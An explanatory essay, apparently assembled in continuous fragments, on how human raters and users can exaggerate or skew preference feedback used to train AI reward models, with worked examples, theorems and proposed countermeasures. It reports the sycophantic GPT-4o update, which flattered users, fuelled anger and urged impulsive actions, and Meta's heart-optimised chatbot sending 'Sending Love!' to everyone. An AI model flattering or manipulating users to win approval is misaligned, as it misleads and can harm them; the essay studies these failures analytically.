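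The fourth method uses larger weights. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a scheme that multiplies the loss by 1, 3 or 10, depending on how much better the chosen answer is. In the system that inspired it, an AI judge rated how much better each chosen answer was, so human raters could not inflate the ratings. If human raters supplied them, someone who exaggerated could get ten times the weight of someone who reported a slight preference.

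The effect of exaggeration depends on which side the exaggerators are on. If a tenth of each side habitually marked mild preferences as strong, both totals would grow by the same proportion and the scaled gap would stay at −0.20. The gap would also be −0.20 if all 100 raters marked every preference as strong, but the labels would then contain no information about strength. Once that habit is common, an honest rater with a mild preference has a third of the influence of one who exaggerates.

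With a million raters in the same proportions, all these gaps would be identical.

Wang and colleagues suggest that scaling makes training more robust to mistakes, because raters rarely get the direction wrong when one answer is much better. That is plausible for honest mistakes, but a rater who exaggerates puts her misleading labels where the loss gives them the most weight.

Three to five raters labelled each pair in the researchers' own data. Before fitting the reward model, the researchers also averaged the three most similar labels for each pair and rounded the result. Three labels of "slightly better" give a strength of 1. If one of the three raters marks "much better" instead, the average is 1.67, which rounds to 2, and the pair counts double. With five raters, that label would usually be one of the two left out.

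### Strength labels that nobody meant to inflate

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) kept the scaled loss for a larger dataset, with 40,476 samples and more than 6,400 raters. One company managed the raters for general, science and coding prompts, and their labels clustered around "better". Another company managed the multilingual raters, who more often said "slightly better" or disagreed about which answer was better. The researchers suggest that the first company may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving less difference between the answers. If the first explanation is right, the scaled loss gives some subjects extra weight because of how one company trained its raters. A single rater can also cause a whole sample to be removed from the dataset by saying that neither answer is valid.

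Raters can also express the strength of a preference as a probability. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes reward models that learn from stated chances, such as a 70% preference for the first answer, instead of a plain choice. If several raters each state a chance, the loss is still the one for pairwise choices, but p is now the mean of their reports, and the fitted gap is log(p/(1 − p)). A rater who believes 70% and expects the others to average 50% should report 100% to pull the mean toward 70%. Asking for probabilities instead of plain choices therefore brings back the incentive to exaggerate, even with the same loss.

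Some researchers try to measure how strong a preference is without asking for a number. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses judgments of which of two preferences is stronger. A rater can't say that both are, so overstating one means understating the other. *ResponseRank* (2025) compares strength signals such as the time a rater takes, her stated strength, and how much raters agree. Using stated strength raised accuracy on RewardBench by only 0.6 percentage points, which could have been chance. The study attributes this partly to noise in the labels and partly to having too few pairs with different labels. If stated strength adds so little, developers may lose little by ignoring it, but the larger gain in *HelpSteer2-Preference* suggests they could lose more.

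### Raters who choose what to rate

When a method counts every label equally, people who label more pairs have more influence. Suppose the ten keen raters in the example each labelled three similar pairs of formal and chatty answers, while everyone else labelled one. The keen raters would contribute 30 labels, and the total would again be 65 to 55, even though no label was false or inflated.

How far raters can concentrate on the subjects they care about depends on the task. In a typical labelling job, the developers decide which rater sees which pair. But Llama 2's raters wrote their own prompts, so someone with strong views on medicine or politics could have written almost entirely about that subject. The raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* could skip tasks they felt unable to judge. This helps developers, because an uninformed label is mostly noise, but it also lets raters save their effort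 for the subjects that matter to them.

Users of a finished chatbot have much more freedom, because they can ignore the feedback buttons. Suppose 1,000 people see an answer, and 900 mildly like it while 100 strongly dislike it. If one in a hundred of the first group and half of the second group click a button, the developers get 9 thumbs up and 50 thumbs down. The answer looks unpopular, although 90% of the people who saw it liked it. Each click is honest and counts once, but strong opinions still get more weight, as they would with a strength label, because the people who hold them are more likely to click. A user can therefore exaggerate by rating an answer they would otherwise have left unrated.

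*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model on heart-shaped "Love" reactions in its chatbot. Users gave a heart to about 0.1% of messages. The researchers counted the rest as zeros and fitted the chance that an answer would receive a heart. By the same derivation as for pairwise choices, the fitted chance for a type of answer is how often it received a heart, as a share of the times it was shown. If 10,000 people see a type of answer and ten give it a heart, ten more of them doing so would double its fitted chance.

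The hearts clustered in a few areas, such as recommendations, personal writing and conversations in which people bonded with the chatbot. The reward model also tended to penalise justified refusals, since people seldom give them hearts. The researchers don't attribute any of this to strategy, but it shows how much people's choice of what to rate can affect scores even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. The researchers raised the share of messages with hearts in their training data from 0.1% to 10%. This made rare hearts easier to learn from, but it multiplied the odds of a heart by the same factor for every type of answer, so it didn't change which type ranked highest.

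### One label can affect many prompts

So far, each pair of answers has had its own fitted gap. But as Whitfill and Slocum point out, most datasets contain only one comparison of any two answers, so the share p can't be calculated for a single pair. A reward model can still give sensible scores because it is a neural network that uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a label on one prompt also changes the scores of answers to other prompts.

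A very simple reward model shows how sharing a parameter across prompts affects a rater's influence. Suppose the score depends only on whether an answer is formal or chatty, and the developers have 100 labels for each of 1,000 prompts. If they fitted each prompt separately, one label would have a weight of 1/100 on its own prompt and none on the others. With a shared parameter, the fitted gap between the formal and chatty scores is log(p/(1 − p)) for every prompt, where p is the share of all 100,000 labels that favour the formal answer. One label then has a weight of only 1/100,000 on each prompt, but it affects all 1,000 prompts, so its total weight is still 1/100.

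When different subjects share a reward model, raters have a new reason to mislabel. Suppose a rater, Tess, wants formal answers to medical questions and chatty answers to cooking questions. If she cares more about medicine, she should mark the formal answer as better in both cases, because her cooking labels also affect the medical answers. A real reward model can learn that the two subjects differ, which weakens this motive, but it can't keep every subject separate.

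A rater's weight also depends on both the number of raters and the number of labels that bear on the same feature. If only five labels in a huge dataset concern warnings about drug doses, each has a weight of about one fifth on that question. In one of their proofs, Kleine Buening and colleagues use an extreme case in which a single rater sways the trained model by overstating a preference about a feature that matters to nobody.

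Experiments confirm that the effects of real labels spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They then tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Labels used for training | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
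|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Adding the helpfulness labels to the harmlessness labels made the reward model much more useful, but the model also gave harmful answers a higher score more often. The helpfulness raters had not been asked about harm.

Whitfill and Slocum observed trade-offs of this kind with *direct preference optimisation*, a method that trains a language model on the choices without a separate reward model. They followed 100 test examples during training. The overall loss fell, but for 27% of the prompts it ended up higher than at the start. A rater who cares about one of those prompts could end up worse off because of labels on quite different ones.

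### From a small lead to a clear winner

The scores are only an intermediate step. Developers use them to train a language model, with a penalty for straying from the original model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the exact result of this trade-off when there is a fixed set of possible answers. The best new probability for each answer is proportional to

(original probability) × e^(score/τ),

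where τ is the strength of the penalty. If two answers were equally likely at first and d is the gap between their scores, the odds of the first answer become e^(d/τ).

The next table applies this to the 100 raters, using the loss scaled by 1 and 3.

| Strength of penalty (τ) | Chance of a formal answer if everyone is honest | Chance if ten raters exaggerate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 84% |
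| 0.01 | nearly 0% | nearly 100% |

With a penalty of 1, the language model's share of formal answers equals their share of the weighted votes, so the outcome is an average. With a weak penalty, the model almost always gives whichever kind of answer has more weighted votes. The ten exaggerators move the average by nine percentage points when the penalty is 1, but when it is weak they change which kind of answer the model almost always gives.

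A weak penalty also makes the average work something like the all-or-nothing vote on Nora's library and pool. Suppose τ is 0.01 and the developers use plain votes. If the raters are split 50–50 and one of them switches to the formal answer, the chance of a formal answer jumps from 50% to 98%. If they are split 45–55, one switch makes no noticeable difference.

Penalties this weak are realistic. In their 2024 experiments, Wang and colleagues got their best language model with a penalty of 0.01. A penalty's effect depends on the size of the scores, and their reward model's scores on RewardBench ran from about −33 to 3, so many gaps would have been far larger than those in the table. But training usually stops before it reaches the ideal result, and their best version came from step 95. The formula therefore shows the direction in which training changes the model, and probably overstates the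 size of the change.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that as the penalty weakens, any advantage in average reward eventually outweighs closeness to the original model, and training can then leave the model with very few different answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to the goal of maximising average reward. The penalty opposes the pressure this goal creates but doesn't remove it.

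Some developers use the scores directly to select answers. For Llama 2, Meta had the language model write several answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest score, and trained the model on it. Only the order of the scores matters here, so a lead of 0.01 has the same effect as a lead of 5. Suppose the model writes four answers, each equally likely to be formal or chatty, and every formal answer scores slightly higher than every chatty one. A formal answer wins unless all four are chatty, which means it wins 15 times out of 16 (94%). Exaggeration therefore helps only if it changes which answer scores higher, which it did under the scaled loss but not with margins.

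When developers combine several reward signals, the size of a response's lead can matter again, because a large lead on one signal can outweigh a competing response's small lead on another. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the flattering behaviour of the company's April 2025 update to a combination of changes. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The added signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made this worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

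Meta's experiment with hearts shows how much a few users' preferences can affect a model trained this way. Han and colleagues trained language models with different weights on the heart signal, alongside separate signals for helpfulness and safety, and picked the best of four answers at each step. In a live test, the version with the highest weight received 28% more hearts than the version without the signal. It also had a bubblier tone and scored lower on helpfulness and safety. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the model started ending its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!", even to the great majority of users, who had never given it a heart.

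## Strategic raters in AI training: results and observations

The users who gave hearts to Meta's chatbot were probably reacting to messages they liked, not trying to change the model. Several research groups have worked out what could happen if raters did try. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat the problem in the most detail.

### One strategic rater

In the model, each of k raters labels n pairs of answers that the developers choose in advance. Each answer has features, such as formality or length, and each rater places a positive or negative value on each feature. The raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, so a rater with a weaker preference chooses less consistently. A strategic rater labels the pairs as if her values were different, to change the finished AI model.

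This lets raters exaggerate even when each label is just a choice between two answers. Suppose Uma values a formal answer 0.4 points more than a chatty one. Her honest labels would favour the formal answer about 60% of the time. If she picks it 95% of the time instead, the gap fitted to her labels is log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9 points, roughly seven times her real preference.

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the developers want to maximise the raters' average satisfaction with the finished model. They prove that two published methods for combining people's preferences, Pessimistic Social Welfare and MaxMin-RLHF, are not strategy-proof. Under Pessimistic Social Welfare, a single strategic rater can in the worst case reduce average satisfaction from nearly the maximum to almost zero, even if every rater supplies a very large number of labels.

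Their proof uses a rater who strongly disagrees with everyone else and pretends to care about a feature that matters to nobody. In a simplified version, raters can value each feature anywhere from −1 to 1. Nine raters value formality at 1, and this time Uma values it at −1. Answer A scores 1 for formality. Answer B scores −1 and also contains 20 links, which nobody cares about. If everyone labels honestly, A's total is 8 and B's is −8. Uma can't exaggerate her dislike of formality, which is already at the limit. But if she labels as though she valued each link at 1, B's total rises to 12 and the developers train the model to prefer B.

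With a thousand raters, B would need about 2,000 links for this trick to work. In realistic cases, then, one rater's influence may still shrink as the group grows. The researchers prove their result for any number of raters, but only as a worst case.

They also prove that, with k raters, any exactly strategy-proof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction in the worst case. The proof treats training as an election and applies a version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategy-proof rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. For example, suppose a method always follows the first of ten raters. She values answer X at 1 and answer Y at 0.99, while the other nine value X at 0 and Y at 1. The method picks X, which is worth 1 in total, over Y, which is worth 9.99.

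### When plain votes are strategy-proof

Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a much more favourable result. They prove that ordinary pooled training is strategy-proof if raters always choose the answer they prefer, however slight the preference, and if the training questions match those the finished model will face. The model then gives each answer as often as a randomly drawn rater would choose it. Raters can't exaggerate because a label shows only which answer they prefer, not how strongly. If they voted for the other answer, the model would give their preferred one less often.

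The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions. Uma could exaggerate because her honest choices were inconsistent, while Wojtowicz and colleagues' exact result assumes that choices are consistent. They also treat each question as a choice between two answers, so nobody can help a favourite by falsely ranking a third answer above its main rival. Finally, they assume that a rater's satisfaction rises steadily with how often the AI gives the rater's preferred answer, so nobody has a reason to vote falsely to get a mixture of answers.

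In this model too, strategy-proofness reduces total satisfaction, because a strong preference counts no more than a weak one. If a few people care intensely and the majority barely cares, almost all of that satisfaction can be lost. The researchers found only a limited loss in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers.

### A median of separate fits

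Kleine Buening and colleagues get around their impossibility result by assuming that developers can adjust every feature independently, for example by making answers more formal without making them longer. They then propose a four-step method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates).

1. Fit each rater's labels separately, to estimate the value that the rater places on each feature.
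2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
3. Take the median across raters for each feature. Because of the margins of error, this gives a range of possible medians.
4. Score every possible model by its worst result within that range, and choose the model with the highest score.

If the estimates were exact, Uma would gain nothing by inflating her values. But estimation errors can change which rater is in the middle, and this leaves some room for misreporting. The researchers prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, a rater's gain from misreporting is at most

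C × κ × √((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where C is a constant, d is the number of features, and κ is larger the less well the rater's pairs cover the models that training could produce. The rater can't change κ, because it depends on the pairs and not on the labels. This table gives the value of the square root for ten features and a δ of 0.05.

| | 100 labels per rater | 10,000 labels per rater |
|---|---|---|
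| 100 raters | 0.42 | 0.042 |
| 1,000,000 raters | 0.52 | 0.052 |

Collecting a hundred times as many labels from each rater reduces the limit on the gain to a tenth, while adding more raters raises it slightly. The actual gain may still be smaller in a larger group, because one person is less likely to affect a median, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

The method also needs many labels from each rater. With k raters who each supply n labels, its shortfall from the best possible model has two parts, one that shrinks roughly as 1/√k and one that grows roughly as k/√n. If there were ten times as many raters, each would have to supply about a hundred times as many labels to keep the second part from growing. Real datasets have far fewer labels per rater than the method needs. Even if five people had labelled every sample in HelpSteer3-Preference, the average rater would have supplied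 only about 32 labels.

### Payments and reweighting

Other researchers try to make honest reporting the best strategy. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a company that trains one language model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a score for every possible answer, with the highest score set to 1. A group that values three answers at 1, 0.6 and 0.2 does better by reporting 1, 0.6 and 0, whatever the other groups report, because the model then gives the group's least favourite answer less often.

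The researchers address this by charging each group for the loss its participation causes the others. If the others' total satisfaction would be 10 without the group and 9 with it, the group pays 1. In experiments with a Llama 2 model and two simulated groups, one wanting harmless answers and the other funny ones, a group gained by polarising its scores or overstating its size, but the payments cancelled out these gains. Calculating the exact payments takes an extra training run for each group, which would be impractical with thousands of individual raters.

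Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reward raters with influence instead of money. Raters state how likely it is that one answer will turn out better than another. The system averages their reports, later learns which answer was better, and reduces each rater's weight in proportion to their squared error. A rater who thinks the probability is 70% expects a squared error of 0.21 if she reports 70% and 0.30 if she reports 100%. If she faced this choice in every round, under the settings Hao and Duan recommend for 100 raters and 100 rounds, she would end with nearly seven times as much weight by reporting 70% as by reporting 100%.

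The proof in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) assumes that raters want as much weight as possible over the whole period. A rater who only wants to change this week's average still does best to report 100% if the others' reports are lower. The method also needs a right answer that can be checked afterwards. Hao and Duan apply it to questions such as whether a road was congested, which road sensors can confirm, but they acknowledge that most crowdsourced tasks offer no such check.

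*Peer prediction* pays raters by scoring how their labels correlate with other people's, so it doesn't need a right answer to check against. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that these schemes usually guarantee only that honesty maximizes a rater's average score, so honesty may not be the best choice if a bonus depends on passing a threshold. They designed a scheme for yes-or-no labels in which honesty gives a rater a better chance of reaching any given score.

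The training method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) limits what a whole group of raters can achieve by misreporting. If the group makes up a share w of the raters, misreporting can't raise the chance that the model gives the group's favourite answer above (w + 1)/2. This limit is 80% for a group with 60% of the raters and 50.5% for one with 1%, so it is very loose for small groups, though standard training has no such limit.

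These approaches differ in what happens as the number of raters grows.

| Work | Approach | Effect of adding more raters |
|---|---|---|
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Median of separate fits | The limit on a rater's gain rises slightly |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues | Pooled votes between two answers | A rater's influence shrinks with their share of the labels |
| Sun and colleagues | Charges for groups | A group's influence shrinks relative to the others', but without charges it can still gain by exaggerating |
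| Hao and Duan | Weights based on accuracy | A rater starts with an equal share, which is smaller in a larger group, but accurate raters gain weight over time |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pay based on other raters' labels | A rater's influence shrinks, but the pay for each label needn't |
| Kim and colleagues | Limit on groups | The limit approaches one half as a group's share approaches zero |

Peer prediction has an advantage in very large groups. Even a small bonus for honesty could outweigh the tiny gain from steering the model.

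### Paid raters

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls annotators strategic agents "once they understand the aggregation rule", but a paid rater may never learn the rule. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that preference labels come from paid annotators, often crowdworkers or contractors, in managed production systems. These workers may not know which model their labels will train, let alone how other raters have voted.

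Their instructions also restrict what they can push for. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a chatbot that plays characters created by users. Trained annotators compared replies by how engaging they were and answered set questions, such as whether the chatbot had refused a request for no good reason. Meta asked them to judge engagement, not to say how they wanted chatbots to behave.

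In one of Meta's tests, three annotators judged each pair of replies. The researchers then measured how often reward models agreed with the annotators' unanimous judgments. A reward model trained only on unanimous labels agreed 70.9% of the time, and one trained on a randomly chosen label for each pair agreed 71.0%, compared with 66.8% before training. Individual quirks and mistakes apparently cancelled out, but a slant that many raters shared would not, and unanimous labels could contain it too.

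Paid raters sometimes misreport for money. Hao and Duan cite evidence that many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, falsely claim to have the background or equipment that better-paid tasks require. This is strategic, but these workers aim to earn more, not to change a model.

Companies therefore check raters' work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), by researchers at Imperial College London and Meta, recommends test questions that have a nearly certain answer and look like the rest of the task. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) suggests having raters label some pairs twice, because preferences often have no right answer to check against. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how each rater's labels tend to differ from a true preference, and allows for careless and hostile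 raters.

These checks are better at catching carelessness than exaggeration. Uma would pass the test questions by choosing the obviously better answer. If she always chose the formal answer, she would seem more consistent than an honest rater. Comparing her labels with other people's might expose her, but it could also penalise someone who sincerely holds a minority view. Where raters report how strongly they prefer an answer, a company could include pairs that experts consider almost equally good and look for people who call one answer "much better".

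A more basic reason to doubt that paid raters push their own views is that, on some questions, they may also have no real view to exaggerate. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many labels don't represent a genuine preference, especially on complex questions about values.

### Users who give feedback

Users of a finished chatbot have more reason to care how it behaves, and nobody tells them what to reward. There is good evidence that people use feedback strategically when it affects their own recommendations. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) tested this in a laboratory experiment. Participants who learned that an algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants who learned that it mainly used the time they spent on each item. Nearly half of the participants said they behaved strategically on real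 platforms, and some ignored content they liked so that they wouldn't get too much of it.

But a person's feedback strongly affects their own recommendations, and they can soon see whether it worked. In a model that millions of people share, one click makes no visible difference. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes some TikTok users whose situation was closer to that of people sharing a model. They changed whom they followed and what they shared partly to influence other people's feeds, because they believed the platform was suppressing marginalised groups. People may therefore try to steer a shared system if they think the cause is important enough.

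Developers have their own reasons to be cautious about user feedback. Nie and colleagues used their trained annotators' judgments as the main reward, because users' signals were still noisy after heavy filtering. They tried five user signals, including thumbs down, but kept only thumbs up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, and used these two to select training examples. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and giving less weight to people whose choices suggest poor judgment. Like the checks on paid raters, this would not detect someone who prefers the right answer but overstates how strongly they prefer it.

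### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

A model can go wrong because of user feedback even if every user is honest. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

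In its fuller account in May, OpenAI described the new reward signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down, and explained why it had missed the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

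Someone who enjoys a flattering answer and clicks thumbs up is reporting honestly. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 people click thumbs up on a flattering answer, and 20 out of 1,000 do so on a more candid one. A reward model that predicts clicks correctly scores the flattering answer higher, and training on that small difference can make flattery a habit of the trained model. The mistake is to treat what people enjoy at the time as a measure of what is good for them. Limiting the effect of extreme reports wouldn't correct this, because no thumbs up is more extreme than another.

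Paid raters can also favour agreeable answers, but not in every dataset. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared how often raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, and 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare chatbots. It was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries designed to capture diverse values. In about 70% of the Community Alignment comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. The study concludes that annotators' general preference for agreement is too simple an explanation for sycophancy.

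Nie and colleagues describe another model that became more extreme without any sign of strategic feedback. The twelfth version of Meta's chatbot used far more emojis than earlier versions. Its reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's 70.7% of the time, but the company's measure of how deeply users engaged with the chatbot fell by 2.9%. The researchers concluded that they had optimised too strongly for an imperfect reward model. So a shift towards extreme answers is not evidence that raters' feedback has become more extreme.

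### How to detect strategic exaggeration

There appears to be no documented case of raters giving an AI developer increasingly extreme feedback for strategic reasons. Hao and Duan mention a user who rates an answer 0 or 10 to pull the overall rating towards their true opinion, but only as an illustration. Hao and Duan's simulations use randomly generated preferences, and the groups in Sun and colleagues' experiments were also simulated.

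Data on how raters use their scales are also scarce. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the labels for general, science and coding prompts clustered around "better", although raters who wanted the most influence would have chosen "much better". This suggests that exaggeration was not widespread among those raters, though a few may have exaggerated. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) examines labelling strategies using scores from the earlier HelpSteer2 dataset. Its strategies are the weights that simulated raters give to qualities such as correctness and verbosity, not attempts to manipulate a model.

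Extreme labels could become more common over time for reasons other than strategic exaggeration. The newer answers might differ more in quality, the developer might have changed its instructions, or people with moderate opinions might have stopped giving feedback. The developer could check the first explanation by showing the same raters some of the old pairs of answers again, and the last by following the same people over time.

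An experiment would provide stronger evidence. Developers could show the same pairs to two randomly chosen groups of raters. They could tell one group that a "much better" label counts three times as much as "slightly better", and tell the other that only the direction counts. If 13% of labels in the first group were "much better" and 10% in the second, about 1,800 independent labels per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Developers would need more labels if each rater supplied several.

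The first group might also just be thinking harder about the scale. Strategic raters would exaggerate mainly where they expected others to disagree, while people who simply like strong labels would use them everywhere. Strategic raters would also respond to news. For example, they would start to favour chatty answers after learning that the model had become too formal for them.

Developers could also tell some raters that their labels will be pooled with those of ten other people, and tell others that theirs will be pooled with those of a million. The second group should be more honest only if misreporting has some downside for them.

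## Rescaling each rater's scores: normalization and ranks

A developer who can't tell which raters exaggerate may still be able to make exaggeration less effective. *Normalization* means rescaling each rater's scores to a common centre and spread before combining them. This changes what a strategic rater can achieve, although normalization is usually used for other reasons. *ELQA* (2022), which presents a collection of questions and answers about English, used it because some raters could be more generous than others even if they agreed on which answers were better.

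### Four ways to rescale

Suppose Vera scores five answers, A to E, from 0 to 100. Her honest scores are 30, 40, 50, 70 and 85. Their mean m is 55. Their standard deviation d is 20, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. In the table, s is a score, K is the number of answers and r is an answer's rank, counting from the worst.

| Method | Formula | A | B | C | D | E |
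|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | s | 30 | 40 | 50 | 70 | 85 |
| Mean-centring | s − m | −25 | −15 | −5 | 15 | 30 |
| Z-score | (s − m)/d | −1.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Stretching to a fixed range | (s − lowest)/(highest − lowest) | 0 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Percentile rank | (r − ½)/K | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Suppose Vera exaggerates by moving every score 40% further from 50, so her scores become 22, 36, 50, 78 and 99. The last three rows stay the same. Mean-centring cancels only a uniform shift, such as adding ten points to every score. It does not cancel this stretch, which puts E 42 points above her mean instead of 30.

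For the third method, "lowest" and "highest" have to be Vera's own lowest and highest scores. *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) instead used the ends of the rating scale, so a score s from 1 to 5 became (s − 1)/4. That only changes the units, so an exaggerator keeps all her extra influence.

Rescaling limits Vera's total influence, but none of the four methods stops her from changing how she divides it among the answers. If she reports 0, 0, 0, 0 and 100, the z-score of E rises from 1.5 to 2. But the z-score of A also rises, from −1.25 to −0.5, although she thinks A is the worst answer.

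### How to spend a fixed budget

Let sₖ now stand for Vera's score for answer k after rescaling, and suppose the developers average the rescaled scores. With weight w, she contributes wsₖ to the final score of answer k. Let gₖ be what it is worth to her to raise that final score by one point. If her weight is tiny, she can't move any final score far enough to change gₖ noticeably, so her report is worth approximately

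w(g₁s₁ + g₂s₂ + … + gₖsₖ),

with one term for each answer. The weight multiplies the whole sum. As long as the g's stay the same, her best report is therefore the same in a group of a thousand as in a group of a million, and it depends on what the rescaling holds fixed.

If the rescaling fixes the range, she should give the highest score to every answer with a positive g and the lowest to every answer with a negative g. This is the familiar all-or-nothing report. (If all the g's are positive, she still has to put something at the bottom, and she should choose the answer with the smallest g.)

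If the rescaling fixes the sum of a rater's absolute scores, each unit of absolute score she gives answer k is worth |gₖ| to her. She should put the whole total on the answer with the largest |gₖ|.

With a fixed sum of squares, by contrast, each further point on the same answer uses up more of the sum than the last. Raising sₖ slightly uses about 2sₖ of the sum per point and gains her gₖ per point, so she gains gₖ/(2sₖ) per unit of the sum used. If that ratio were higher for one answer than for another, she could gain by shifting some of the sum from the second to the first. At her best report the ratios are all equal, so her scores are proportional to the g's.

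Z-scores fix the sum of the scores at zero and the sum of their squares at K, so Vera does best by converting the g's themselves to z-scores. The table shows her best rescaled scores under each kind of budget.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of raising the answer (g) | −5 | −3 | −1 | 3 | 6 |
| Range fixed at 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute scores add up to 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
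| Squares add up to 5 (z-scores) | −1.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The last row matches Vera's honest z-scores because the g's in this example are proportional to how far each answer is above or below her average.

Some evaluations implicitly fix the sum of each rater's absolute scores. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) describes a method that multiplies each rater's error scores by a constant so that all raters have the same mean. This keeps harsh raters from dominating the result. But if error scores can't be negative, raters who score the same number of items also end up with the same total. A strategic rater would assign her whole total to the one system she most wanted to do badly.

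### When the z-score report is honest

Z-scores reward an honest report only if the g's follow the rater's true opinions. Whether they do depends on what she wants and on what everyone else reports.

Suppose Vera cares about the answers that the finished language model gives, and the developers train it by the formula in which an answer's odds grow with e^(score/τ). If the model now gives answer k with probability pₖ, raising that answer's score is worth

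gₖ = pₖ(vₖ − V)/τ,

where vₖ is how much she values the answer and V is the average value to her of what the model now gives. If all five answers are equally likely, the g's are proportional to her distances from the mean, and honesty is best.

If the model gives answer C 60% of the time and each of the others 10%, then V is 52.5 and C matters more to her than its score suggests. Her best report has the same shape as scores of about 34, 43, 41, 71 and 86. She lowers C from 50 to about 41, which puts it below B, but the rest of her report is nearly honest.

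The distortion is much larger if Vera wants the published scores to match her own opinions, as people do in the averaging game. Suppose all the other raters agree with her except that they prefer C to D, scoring the five answers 30, 40, 70, 50 and 85. If b is her honest z-score for an answer, a is the others' average z-score, and she minimises the sum of squared distances, her best scores are proportional to

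b − (1 − w)a.

| Number of equal raters | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | −1.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −0.93 | −0.56 | −0.93 | 1.30 | 1.12 |
| 5 | −0.42 | −0.25 | −1.42 | 1.58 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.58 | 1.58 | 0.00 |

In the group of a million, Vera would submit something like 50, 50, 0, 100 and 50. She uses her whole budget on the two answers where she disagrees with the others, and gives her favourite answer the same score as her least favourite. She distorts her report more when her weight is smaller, just as she does under the plain average.

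To do this, she has to know which answers the others misjudge. If she has no idea, she expects every answer to have an average z-score of zero. Under the formula, her best scores are then proportional to b, and she reports honestly. Normalization by z-scores therefore works best when raters can't guess where they disagree with the rest of the group.

### Influence at a squared price

Economists arrived at the same budget by modifying point voting. In ordinary point voting, each person divides a fixed number of points among several issues, and almost always does best to put them all on one. In 1979, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed making a person's influence on an issue the square root of the points they put on it, so that twice the influence requires four times as many points. Tideman and Plassmann (2016) describe the proposal in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal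 Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*.

Suppose Nora has 100 points, and a unit of influence is worth 4 to her on the library's budget and 3 on the pool's. Under ordinary point voting, she would spend all 100 on the library. Under Hylland and Zeckhauser's rule, she spends 64 on the library and 36 on the pool, which gives her influence of 8 and 6. Her influence is then in the same 4-to-3 ratio as her values, as it is with a fixed sum of squares.

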